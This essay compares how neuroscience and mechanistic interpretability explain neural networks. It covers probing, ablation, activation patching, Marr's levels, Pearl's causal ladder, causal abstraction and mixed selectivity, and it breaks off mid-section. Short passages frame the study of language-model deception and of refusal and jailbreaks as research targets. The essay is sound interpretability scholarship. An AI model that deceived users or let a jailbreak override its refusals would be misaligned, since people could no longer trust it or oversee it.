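# Obstacles to explaining neural networks, and what neuroscience and machine learning can borrow from each other

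## What do the two fields study, and what can each observe?

Neuroscience studies nervous systems, and much of it tries to explain how the activity of brain cells produces perception, movement and thought. Interpretability, a younger field, tries to explain how a trained artificial neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, produces its outputs. The branch called *mechanistic* interpretability looks for the causes inside the network. Other branches study which parts of an input influenced a decision, such as which details of a loan application led a bank's software to refuse it.

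Brains and artificial networks both consist of many simple elements, each of which takes in signals from others, combines them and passes on a result. Nobody wrote down the procedure that either follows. Evolution, growth and experience shaped the brain, and an automatic training process set the numbers in the artificial network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

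### Inside an artificial network

The basic element is a *unit*. (Machine-learning papers usually call it a neuron, a word best kept for the biological cell.) A unit receives some numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products together with a constant $b$, and passes the sum through a fixed function $f$:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The result $a$ is the unit's *activation*. One common choice of $f$ turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function $f$ must be nonlinear, because a stack of linear units could compute no more than a single weighted sum.

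Units sit in *layers*, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training starts from random weights. A program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this very many times. The resulting networks are large. AlexNet, the image classifier that showed the potential of this approach in 2012, has 8 layers and 60 million parameters (the weights and constants together). *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2019) already described it as small compared with its successors.

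Current language models use a design called the transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each. Besides ordinary units, it contains *attention heads*, which move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes how strongly to draw on each earlier token, then adds their contributions in those proportions. In "the keys to the cabinet are", a head might carry the fact that "keys" is plural to the place where the verb is needed. A *circuit* is a subset of units, heads and connections that together carry out one such behaviour.

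### Inside a brain circuit

A neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane, and signals from other neurons raise or lower it. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a *spike*, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond. The spike travels along a fibre to the *synapses*, the junctions with other neurons, where it typically releases chemicals that excite or inhibit the next cell. The strength of a synapse corresponds roughly to a weight, and the rate of spiking to an activation. The comparison is loose because a spike is an all-or-nothing event in time, while an activation is a number.

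Samuel Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard, gives a textbook example of a brain circuit in *Trading places*, a March 2026 essay in The Transmitter. Neuroscientists think that a group of neurons holds the eyes still between movements by exciting one another in a loop, so that their activity persists after the command that started it has ended. Each level of persisting activity corresponds to one eye position, and theorists call the whole range of stable levels a line attractor.

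Loops of this kind are common in brains, but signals only run forward within a single pass through a transformer. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of what neuroscience could offer to AI safety, says this difference limits which methods the fields can borrow from each other. Neuroscientists often treat a looping circuit as a system moving through a space of states, which is not a natural way to describe a transformer.

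### How researchers record, read out and interfere

Neuroscientists *record* a brain by placing electrodes near neurons to pick up their spikes, filming cells that glow when they are active, or scanning the whole head. In a scan, each measured point averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Researchers record an artificial network by saving its activations while the program runs. In both fields, the oldest kind of analysis is to find which inputs most strongly activate a given neuron or unit. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel used this approach to find neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges in one small part of the visual field, work that won them a Nobel prize.

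Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers both train simple models to read properties off recorded activity. Neuroscientists call this *decoding*, and interpretability researchers call it *probing*. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a network with three units. If its activations over many texts about cats average [0.8, 0, 0.35], those three numbers define a direction, and later activations that point the same way are evidence that cats have come up again. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. David Bau, who studies the internals of neural networks at Northeastern University, told Yascha Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that most questions in his field come down to two: "what does it know, and what does it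 use?"

To answer the second of Bau's questions, researchers have to interfere with the system. *Ablation* means removing or silencing a part to see what changes. In a brain, permanent ablation is called a lesion and temporary ablation an inactivation, and the two can have different effects. In zebra finches, silencing one song region disrupts singing immediately, while destroying the same region causes a deficit from which the birds recover. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn, based on this result, that sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits. They cite a similar problem in language models, where later parts of the network partly compensate for ablated attention heads, by an amount that varies with the input.

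In *activation patching*, a researcher runs a network on two inputs, say "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", copies one part's activation from the first run into the second, and measures the change in output. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that part carries information the answer depends on. *Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations to push the output one way, for example towards a more truthful reply. The closest equivalent in neuroscience is stimulation, with a current from an electrode or with light. Stimulation with light, called optogenetics, requires neurons that carry a gene for a light-sensitive protein, so that a flash can switch them on or off.

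### What each field can measure and change

The table compares researchers' access to brains and to artificial neural networks. Most of it follows Mineault and colleagues, but the rows on gradients and history come largely from Barrett and colleagues. The figures for brains are as of 2024.

| | Artificial network | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The activation of every unit, for any input | Nearly every single neuron only in the worm *C. elegans* and in zebrafish; up to a million neurons at once in mice |
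| Wiring | Every weight | Complete maps for a few small animals, such as *C. elegans* and the fruit fly |
| Noise | None; exact values, even for the sum inside a unit before $f$ acts on it | Neurons in the cortex fire variably, so researchers must estimate the underlying rate |
| Repeatability | The same input gives the same activations, in the original and in any copy | Responses differ between repeats and drift over time, and recording time is short |
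| Precision of intervention | Researchers can replace any activation, edit any weight, delete or swap whole layers | Electrodes and patterned light reach some neurons; there are few ways to reshape a circuit's activity |
| Gradients | A program can compute how a small change in any weight would alter the output | No equivalent |
| History | The learning rule and, in principle, every training example | Genes, development and a lifetime of largely unrecorded experience |

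The entry for noise does not count the variation seen when a chatbot gives two different answers to the same question. That variation comes from a random draw among likely next tokens after the network has computed their probabilities, and a researcher can switch it off.

Bau says a neuroscientist may need five years to study a handful of neurons in a mouse, while a computer scientist can look at billions of signals within minutes. He calls this an "embarrassment of data". The description is fair for anyone who has a model's weights, but the companies that build the most capable models mostly keep their weights and training data private, so outside researchers have this access only to released models.

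Brains also have some advantages as objects of study. Mineault and colleagues point out that neurons with similar responses often sit close together, which makes them easier to find, and that evolution has conserved many principles of neural organisation, so comparing two species can teach us about both. Artificial networks have no such evolutionary inheritance. Some evidence also suggests that their representations are more tangled than the brain's, with more features than units to hold them (the superposition hypothesis).

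### Calls for exchange, and three shared obstacles

Neuroscience and research on artificial neural networks started out close together. Early findings about the visual system influenced the design of networks for recognising images. The two fields later drifted apart, and in 2019 Barrett and colleagues argued that it was time to reunite them. A year later, Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and his colleagues asked what would happen if researchers spent thousands of hours tracing single units and their connections.

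One product of that programme was an account of how an image classifier detects curves. The researchers generated images, and collected patches of natural images, that most strongly excited particular units. They then measured each unit's preferences by presenting artificial curves of varying angle and bend. Finally, they wrote by hand a set of weights that reproduced the main findings, a step that a neuroscientist would envy. Mineault and colleagues observe that much of this work retraced decades of research on contour-sensitive neurons in monkeys.

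Others were more cautious about the parallel. Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022) warned in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial intelligence versus neuroscience* that the two communities mean different things by "interpretability". In The Transmitter in November 2026, Marc Coutanche objected to calling artificial networks "model organisms". He fears that it will distort research funding and lead people to disregard what a shared evolutionary history can explain.

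By 2024, several groups had noticed that researchers in the two fields were making the same complaints. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) set out to answer critics of interpretability and found that cognitive neuroscience had faced similar criticism for years. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) were finishing a paper with much the same message when the Vilas paper appeared. They describe a joint challenge of understanding how distributed neural mechanisms give rise to complex behaviour. Both groups recommend vision scientist David Marr's scheme, which separates what a system computes from how it computes it and from the physical parts that carry out the computation. The complaints concern theory, data and evaluation.

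Vilas and colleagues find no consensus among interpretability researchers on how to build a mechanistic explanation. They describe many neuroscientists as equally lax, saying they settle for showing that a brain region matters without describing what it does. Sharkey and colleagues say that current methods for dividing a network into parts lack solid theoretical foundations. Hu and colleagues say there is no general logic for getting from an experimental result to a claim about mechanism.

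Neuroscientists have too few measurements, and Barrett and colleagues describe the ones they have as sparse, noisy and unstable over time. Interpretability researchers can record as many activations as they want, but they lack well-chosen inputs. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe for a concept is only as good as the examples that define the concept.

The third is evaluation. Barrett and colleagues write that progress in neuroscience is often hard to determine, let alone quantify, and they suggest adopting shared benchmarks, as machine learning does. Sharkey and colleagues treat validating explanations as a separate open problem. Gershman cites results in which an intervention seemed to locate a function in one part of a network, although changes elsewhere could produce the same effect. He concludes that these results should worry people in both fields who rely on such interventions.

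This agreement deserves some weight, but less than one might expect from the number of papers, because the authors read one another's work (Hu and colleagues cite both Vilas and Sharkey) and most of the papers are reviews or position papers. The papers show that researchers in both fields report these obstacles, but experiments are needed to determine how much each one hinders the work.

### Complete access and incomplete understanding

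Researchers have full experimental access to artificial networks but still do not understand them well, which suggests that lack of access is not the main obstacle to explaining the brain. In 2019, Barrett and colleagues noted that researchers could not fully explain how these networks solved their tasks, even with that access and with machinery far simpler than the brain's, and inferred that better instruments for probing neural circuits are necessary but will not be sufficient. He and colleagues note that a complete map of the roughly 300 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, and of their connections, was not enough to explain how the worm behaves.

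GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by present standards but has 307,200 units. It therefore produces about 307 million activations when it processes a passage of a thousand tokens. Researchers can read the exact value of each activation, but a list of those values would not explain how the model works.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argued that neural networks are less opaque than commonly thought. He attributes their apparent opacity to poor tools and a failure of imagination. His best-known example is a unit in an image model that responds both to the faces of cats or foxes and to the fronts of cars. The field had long taken this as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together, but Cammarata thinks the unit detects pointed shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he had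 interpreted only 1.7% of the units in GPT-2 XL in 2023, and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports an estimate near 90% for Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model. That estimate is for "poles", meaning that the positive and negative sides of a unit's activation are counted separately.

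The estimates are preliminary, and the technical paper had not yet appeared at the time of those reports. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, also cautions against reading them as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, because the two figures measure different things. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose. He also doubts that knowing some of what a unit does guarantees a complete picture, even if the numbers are correct. Hindustan Times illustrates this concern with a unit for pointed objects that, when it fires together with a unit for socks, turns out to be part of a plan to take over the world.

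## What would count as an explanation?

Cammarata and Nanda could agree on every measurement of a unit and still disagree about whether anyone had explained it. Neuroscientists have similar disagreements. At a 2017 conference meant to unite cognitive science, neuroscience and artificial intelligence, the neuroscientist Jim DiCarlo asked a panel whether they were "even after the same thing". Jessica Thompson recounts some of the answers in *Towards a common theory of explanation for artificial and biological intelligence*. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, wanted to explain intelligence, which for him meant reproducing animal intelligence in machines. The neuroscientist Jackie Gottlieb would have been content to characterise a system at one level of abstraction, as long as others could reproduce the result.

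### Marr's three levels

Marr's scheme, which dates from the 1970s, separates three questions that people run together when they ask how something works. He and colleagues illustrate it with a supermarket cash register:

- At the *computational* level, the register adds numbers.
- At the *algorithmic* level, it needs a way to represent numbers (decimal digits, binary digits or even Roman numerals) and a procedure that suits the representation. With decimal digits, it can add the rightmost digits first and carry whenever a sum reaches ten.
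- At the *implementation* level, cogs or silicon circuits carry out the steps.

A mechanical cash register can follow the same procedure as an electronic one, and two electronic registers can follow different procedures. An answer at one level therefore narrows the possible answers at the other levels but doesn't determine them.

He and colleagues apply the scheme to deception by language models. At the computational level, researchers would have to define what counts as lying for such a system and identify which inputs lead it to lie. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how the model represents what is true, how it represents an intention to mislead, and how it combines the two into a reply. At the implementation level, they would look for the units and attention heads involved. He and colleagues complain that most interpretability research has focused on the implementation level, with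 some recent work on algorithms, and that the computational level remains relatively neglected. This matters for deception because researchers who have not defined lying cannot tell whether a newly found circuit is used for lying or, say, for writing fiction.

Vilas and colleagues make the related complaint that many interpretability studies stop once they have located a part that affects the behaviour. Philosophers commonly take a mechanism to also include what its parts do and how they are organised in space and time. Similarly, neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits speech processing depends on, but they began to understand what each circuit contributed only after someone had proposed a sequence of computational steps.

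Vilas and colleagues use factual recall to show what a fuller account would look like. They define a fact as a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris), and the task as filling in a missing attribute. Their candidate algorithm, adapted from earlier work, raises the scores of words associated with the subject, with the relation, and with both together. It then combines the scores and picks the word with the highest total. Given "The capital of France is", "France" might raise the scores of "Paris" and "wine", while "capital" might raise those of "Paris" and "London", so "Paris" would have the highest combined score.

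Vilas and colleagues add a level between algorithm and implementation for the basic operations that make up the algorithm. Here they propose a memory made of paired vectors, where one vector in each pair detects a pattern in the input and the other adds the associated information. Attention heads and layers of ordinary units can both implement such a memory. The whole account is specific enough to test, though it may be wrong. For example, it implies that some of the detecting vectors respond strongly to the subject, and that their partners push the output towards that subject's attributes.

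Some researchers, including Olah, advocate studying networks without prior theories, describing the smallest parts first and working upwards. A good reason for this is that researchers who look for a human concept in a network have sometimes been misled, because other mechanisms could produce the same observations. Vilas and colleagues reply that a bottom-up study also rests on assumptions, since somebody has to choose which parts to examine, which inputs to use, and what to count as a response. They point to large projects to map the brain's wiring, which were meant to reveal its organisation but by some accounts delivered much less than they promised. They recommend working both from the bottom up and from the top down.

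### From a finding to a mechanism

Researchers can use Marr's scheme to decide which questions to ask, but not to judge when an experiment has answered one. Hu and colleagues address this with six principles, each marking a point where people tend to infer more than they have found. They number the principle about measurement zero because it applies to all the others.

**Measurement.** The result of an activation-patching experiment can depend on how the researcher altered the input for the comparison run (for instance, by adding random noise or swapping one name for another) and on how they scored the change in output. Hu and colleagues conclude that such choices are part of the evidence, so researchers who make a claim about a mechanism should report how much it depends on those choices.

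**The object of the explanation.** Researchers often begin with units, heads or circuits, and assume that the behaviour is organised at the level where their method works. In one study of the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode task features from a population of neurons after excluding every neuron individually selective for them. Anyone looking only for selective neurons would have missed that information. Looking only at populations can also be a mistake, since Bau and colleagues found single units in an image-generating network whose manipulation changed the pictures in the expected way. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of object as a hypothesis and checking it at the neighbouring levels.

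**Information present and information used.** Bau's two questions, about what information a network contains and what it uses, also apply to human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but activity in only some of those areas predicts how people categorise the object. In language models, how accurately a probe reads a property does not reliably indicate how much the model's behaviour depends on that property.

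If removing a part changes the behaviour, the part is causally relevant, but its role may still be unknown. Removing either the battery or the fuel pump will stop a car, for example, though the two parts do different things. Even relevance can be hard to establish, as with the zebra finches that recovered their song after a lesion. Hu and colleagues ask researchers who want to establish a part's role to state the operation they think it performs, then work out what should change if they are right, where and when it should change, and what should stay the same.

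**Organisation.** Once several parts have plausible roles, a researcher still has to find out how they depend on one another. Hu and colleagues give the example of a mouse experiment that Nuo Li and colleagues published in 2016. They studied the anterior lateral motor cortex, an area found in each hemisphere and involved in planning movements. The mouse receives a cue, waits through a delay, and then moves left or right. During the delay, neurons in both hemispheres show activity that predicts the movement.

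Earlier experiments had shown that the area affects the choice. *Probing Cortical Activity During Head-Fixed Behavior*, a review of such recordings, reports that inhibiting the area in one hemisphere during the delay biases the mouse towards that side. But this result fits several arrangements. Each hemisphere might sustain its own plan through loops among its own neurons, the two might hold duplicates of a single plan, or each might need the other.

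Li and colleagues first briefly silenced one hemisphere's copy. This pushed the activity there off course, but it quickly returned to its earlier pattern once the silencing ended. When they silenced both copies at once, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. If each hemisphere could restore its plan unaided, both should have recovered in the second experiment too. Recovery happened only when the other hemisphere was intact, which suggests that the intact hemisphere had kept the plan and supplied the missing information. Li and colleagues therefore inferred that there are two partly redundant modules, linked so that either can restore the other.

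Both experiments were needed. A researcher who ran only the first might have concluded that each hemisphere repairs itself. Running only the second would have shown that the plan depends on the area, but not how the hemispheres divide the work.

**What stays constant.** The last principle is to identify which aspects of a mechanism stay the same when conditions change, such as with more training, a larger network or a different random starting point. Studies of language models have found circuits that follow much the same algorithm across training and model size, even though different heads carry out the steps. In such cases, the algorithm is a better candidate for a general explanation than a description of particular heads, which captures a detail of one network. The researcher may then need to return to the choice of object, so Hu and colleagues describe their scheme as a loop. They do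 not expect every study to go through all of it.

Experiments support the individual warnings, but not yet the scheme as a whole. Hu and colleagues give no evidence that studies that follow the principles reach more reliable conclusions than other studies.

### Pearl's three rungs

The computer scientist Judea Pearl offers a complementary way to match claims to evidence, a ladder of causal questions with three rungs. The lowest rung is *association*, or whether A goes together with B. The middle rung is *intervention*, or whether changing A changes B. The top rung is *counterfactuals*, or whether B would have been different in a particular case if A had been. Evidence from one rung is not enough by itself to support a claim on the next one up.

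*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to refusal, where a chatbot declines a harmful request. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway.

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations in some layer predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The layer computes refusal, or the model represents refusal there |
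| Intervention | Does replacing those activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | For one prompt that did jailbreak the model, which change in activations would have led to a refusal? | On this run, that change would have produced a refusal | The same change would work on other prompts |

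Let $h$ be the activations in the layer and $y$ be whether the model refuses. A successful probe shows that $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$, meaning that knowing the activations changes the probability of refusal. An intervention concerns $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$, where $do$ means that the researcher sets the activations to $\tilde{h}$ instead of observing them at that value. Setting the activations can give a different probability of refusal from observing them. Suppose an early layer detects that a prompt mentions weapons, and passes this information both to the layer under study and, by a separate route, to the parts that produce the refusal. A probe on the layer under study would predict refusals well, but changing that layer's activations would not affect whether the model refuses.

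Interventions also have limits. Patching a set of heads may be sufficient to change the output without the set being necessary, because another pathway might produce the same behaviour. A researcher can control a model with a direction that reliably steers it towards refusal, but this does not show that the model itself uses that direction to represent refusal. The direction may mix several concepts or push the network into states that it never reaches on its own. A researcher also cannot tell from an average over many prompts what would have happened on a given one.

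Pearl's procedure for answering a counterfactual question has three steps. The researcher infers from the observed run the background conditions that produced it, changes the variable of interest, and works out the result with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching performs only the middle step, and that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are really claims about interventions.

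This seems too strict for some claims about raw activations, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt under identical conditions with one activation changed and observe the outcome. The argument is stronger when the variable is a concept, such as the model's recognition that a request is harmful. Changing a list of numbers may alter several concepts at once, and then it is unclear what the researcher has held fixed. Joshi and colleagues themselves consider it an open question when patching and true counterfactuals coincide.

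They also tried to measure how often papers claim more than their evidence supports. Language models classified 186 claims from 50 papers. Of the claims with a valid score, 53.5% used wording that could suggest a higher rung than the method reached. Ignoring phrases that may be mere convention, such as "the circuit", lowers the figure to 47%. These numbers are a rough guide at best, because the seven models agreed only moderately and people checked the annotations against the original papers for only 12 of the 50. The scheme also treats "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, although many researchers use the word to mean only that a probe can read something. The study therefore measures how readers might misunderstand the papers, and gives little evidence about whether the findings are sound.

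### Testing a proposed algorithm

*Causal abstraction*, a framework that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed over several papers, connects Marr's levels to experiments by providing a test of whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The first step is to describe both as causal models. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a function that gives its value in terms of the others. The variables are activations in a network and intermediate results, such as a running total, in an algorithm. An intervention fixes some variables at chosen values and leaves the remaining functions unchanged.

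The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if interventions on the two have matching effects. The usual test is an *interchange intervention*, a form of activation patching in which the algorithm predicts the outcome. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone proposes that it first computes $S = x + y$ and then adds $z$. They also propose that a particular group of units, $L$, holds $S$. The test goes as follows:

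1. Run the network on 1 + 2 + 3. It should answer 6.
2. Run it on 4 + 5 + 6 and save the activations of $L$. If the hypothesis is right, they stand for 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run 1 + 2 + 3 again, but replace the activations of $L$ with the saved ones.

The hypothesis predicts that the network will now answer 9 + 3 = 12, which is not the right answer to either sum. If it still answers 6, then either $L$ does not hold the first sum or the network does not use it.

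An answer of 12 is encouraging, but with these numbers it is weak evidence. A network that first added the second and third numbers, and held that sum in $L$, would also answer 12, because 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. A different second input tells the two apart:

| What $L$ holds | Answer with $L$ taken from 4 + 5 + 6 | Answer with $L$ taken from 4 + 5 + 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the output depends on | 6 | 6 |
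| The first number | 9 | 9 |
| The sum of the first and second | 12 | 12 |
| The sum of the second and third | 12 | 15 |
| The total | 15 | 18 |

This is why the formal definition covers every pair of inputs. Call the input that the network is processing the base, $b$, and the input that supplies the replacement the source, $s$. If $N$ is the network and $A$ the algorithm, the requirement is

$$N_{L \leftarrow L(s)}(b) = A_{S \leftarrow S(s)}(b) \quad \text{for all } b \text{ and } s$$

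The left side is the network's answer to $b$ when $L$ is set to the value it had on $s$, and the right side is the algorithm's answer after the same exchange.

$L$ can be spread across several of the network's variables, as in the *distributed* interchange interventions that *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) instead presents a way to train a network so that its internal causal structure matches an algorithm chosen in advance. An exact match on every pair of inputs is too much to expect with large language models. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the practical aim as *approximate* causal abstraction, which relaxes the criterion.

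This is a much stricter test than finding a part whose removal hurts performance, because the hypothesis has to predict a specific wrong answer. But somebody must first think of the algorithm, which is easy for addition and very hard for writing an essay. A good match also does not prove that the network works as proposed, since several algorithms may fit the same network, and more may fit if the match only has to be approximate. The method's inventors describe it in counterfactual terms, but Joshi and colleagues place it on the middle rung of Pearl's ladder because it checks for a pattern across pairs of inputs and does not reconstruct the background conditions of a single run.

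### The missing definition

These proposals give researchers ways to criticise an explanation, but not an agreed definition of one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, argue that the field has "no precise notion of a valid interpretation" and that interpretations are often produced by improvisation. They suggest working on the easier problem of determining whether two networks share an interpretation, without having to say what it is.

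Their principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To apply it, they make variants of a network by altering parts that do not matter for the task, then compare the activations. If two networks work the same way, a variant of the first should resemble the second about as closely as it resembles the first. They tested this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures by hand, four that sort the list and two that detect duplicates by counting, and built 100 networks for each. On their scale from 0 to 1, agreement averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures.

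Sun and Toneva then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Average agreement was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, which fits earlier reports that the families use different circuits. If the method holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply the result to a large one. But they would first need to know which parts of each model do not matter, which Sun and Toneva learned from earlier circuit studies. The method therefore leaves open the question of what makes an interpretation valid.

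Philosophers of science define a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce or maintain a phenomenon (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*). A mechanistic explanation shows how a regularity arises from causes, and so indicates how one might change it. This excludes mere correlations. A falling barometer, for example, predicts a storm but does not explain it. The definition also makes the phenomenon part of the explanation. Thompson's later essay, *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, makes the same point: explanations answer questions of the form "why does this happen?". On her account, "explaining the brain" is not a well-formed goal if taken literally, and has to be shorthand for explaining the many things that brains do.

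For this reason, Williams and colleagues think interpretability researchers are wrong to contrast studying mechanisms with studying behaviour. Careful behavioural experiments can show what needs explaining, and a model's errors in unusual cases can be evidence for one algorithm over another. In the addition example, a network that often fails to carry probably adds digit by digit.

Thompson also warns that the feeling of having understood is unreliable. She quotes the philosopher Carl Craver, who writes that the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from that of misunderstanding. The feeling of not understanding is unreliable too, because an explanation that seems unintelligible now may become clear as concepts and tools improve. She therefore rejects the idea that simplicity is a sign of truth, although an explanation that nobody can follow is of little use.

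Thompson also doubts that the philosophers' definition fits artificial networks. In her earlier paper she pointed out that mechanistic accounts in neuroscience require physical components, while a trained network performs the same computation on any make of chip. Causal abstraction partly meets this objection because it treats the variables of a computation as causes, regardless of the hardware. Researchers can intervene on an attention head without knowing which transistors are involved.

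Williams and colleagues also question the assumption that each network has one true decomposition. Biologists do not assume this about organisms. They explain a reflex by the firing of neurons, and the firing of a neuron by the opening and closing of channels in its membrane, and neither account is more real than the other. Williams and colleagues favour *explanatory pluralism*, the view that different purposes call for different descriptions, and they would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Under this view, researchers who only want a chatbot to refuse less often might be satisfied with a direction that they can subtract from its activations. Those who want to know whether it will still refuse given a new kind of jailbreak would need an account of how it recognises harmful requests.

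## Which parts should an explanation be about?

Whatever the purpose of an explanation, a researcher has to choose which parts to describe. Hu and colleagues trace how the usual choice has changed in neuroscience and in interpretability research. Around 1970, some neuroscientists proposed that single cells represent whole objects. From the 1980s, others studied what many neurons convey together, and later how the pattern of activity across a population changes from moment to moment. Interpretability researchers began in the 2010s by studying single units that respond to recognisable objects. They then moved on to features extracted from many units at once, to circuits, and to the geometry and trajectories of activity across whole layers.

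The history was less orderly than this suggests. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues were already discussing concepts spread over many units in 1986, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman traced the path of a small recurrent network's activations as it processed successive words. Cammarata has gone back to single units. The newest choice of parts is therefore not necessarily the best, and each choice needs its own evidence.

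### Neurons that respond to combinations

In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. Single neurons responded to mixtures of task variables, a property called *mixed selectivity*. For instance, a neuron might fire for a cup only when the cup came first.

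Hu and colleagues cite this prefrontal study as a warning against looking only for selective neurons. Rigotti and colleagues removed the neurons' selectivity but kept the cells, although Hu and colleagues describe the study as excluding the selective neurons. Rigotti and colleagues could still decode an aspect of the task from the population when no single neuron was selective for it.

It may seem impossible for a population to carry information that none of its members carries. Two imaginary neurons show how it can happen:

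| What the monkey saw | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cup, in first position | 1 | 1 |
| Key, in first position | 1 | 0 |
| Cup, in second position | 0 | 0 |
| Key, in second position | 0 | 1 |

Neuron 1 indicates only the position. Neuron 2 fires for half of the cups and half of the keys, so on its own it doesn't distinguish the objects. But the two neurons together identify the object, because activity in neuron 2 means a cup when neuron 1 is active and a key when neuron 1 is silent.

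Rigotti and colleagues also argue that mixed selectivity makes the population more useful to the neurons that receive its signals. Suppose that a downstream neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. It should fire for a cup in first position or a key in second position, and stay silent otherwise. Let $a$ be 1 for a cup and 0 for a key, and let $b$ be 1 for first position and 0 for second. No weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ will do, because any weights that make the neuron respond to both of the right cases also make it respond to at least one wrong one. Now add a neuron $c$ that fires only for a cup in first position. The sum

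$$1 - a - b + 2c$$

is 1 in the two right cases and 0 in the others. There are 16 ways to sort the four situations into "fire" and "stay silent". The first two neurons support 14 of them, and all three together support 16.

This works because $c$ responds to a *nonlinear* combination. A neuron that computed $a + b$ would also have mixed selectivity, but it wouldn't let the downstream neuron compute anything new. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* notes that studies have found little purely linear mixing in recordings, and uses "mixed selectivity" to mean the nonlinear kind.

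The four situations lie in a plane when only $a$ and $b$ describe them. Adding $c$ moves one of them out of the plane, so the activity has three dimensions instead of two. Rigotti and colleagues found high-dimensional activity in their recordings, and the dimensionality collapsed on trials where the monkeys made errors. This link between dimensionality and behaviour is only a correlation. A lapse of attention, for example, could both reduce the dimensionality and cause the error.

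A later paper, *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, describes simulations of a reservoir, a type of recurrent network whose internal connections are random and fixed. Across 30 simulations with 1,000 units each, 99.9% of the units showed mixed selectivity. Mixed selectivity can evidently arise without any learning in the internal connections, so finding it in a brain does not show that evolution or experience put it there for a purpose. It may still be useful. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed codes make information transmission more reliable in general, even where no downstream neuron needs the extra flexibility.

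Not all prefrontal neurons are mixed. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same. Some neurons responded only to a number, some only to the decision, and others to combinations. The decision itself occupied a low-dimensional part of the population's activity that did not depend on which numbers the monkey had seen. High dimensionality allows many different readouts, but this low-dimensional code allowed a readout of the decision to generalise to new pairs of numbers.

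### Selective units and important units

A unit that responds only to images of cats looks like a natural subject for an explanation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether such units matter more than others. They used three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), and a 50-layer network trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. For each unit, they calculated an index adapted from neuroscience:

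$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's mean activation for the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its mean activation over all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. A score of 1 means the unit is active for only one class.

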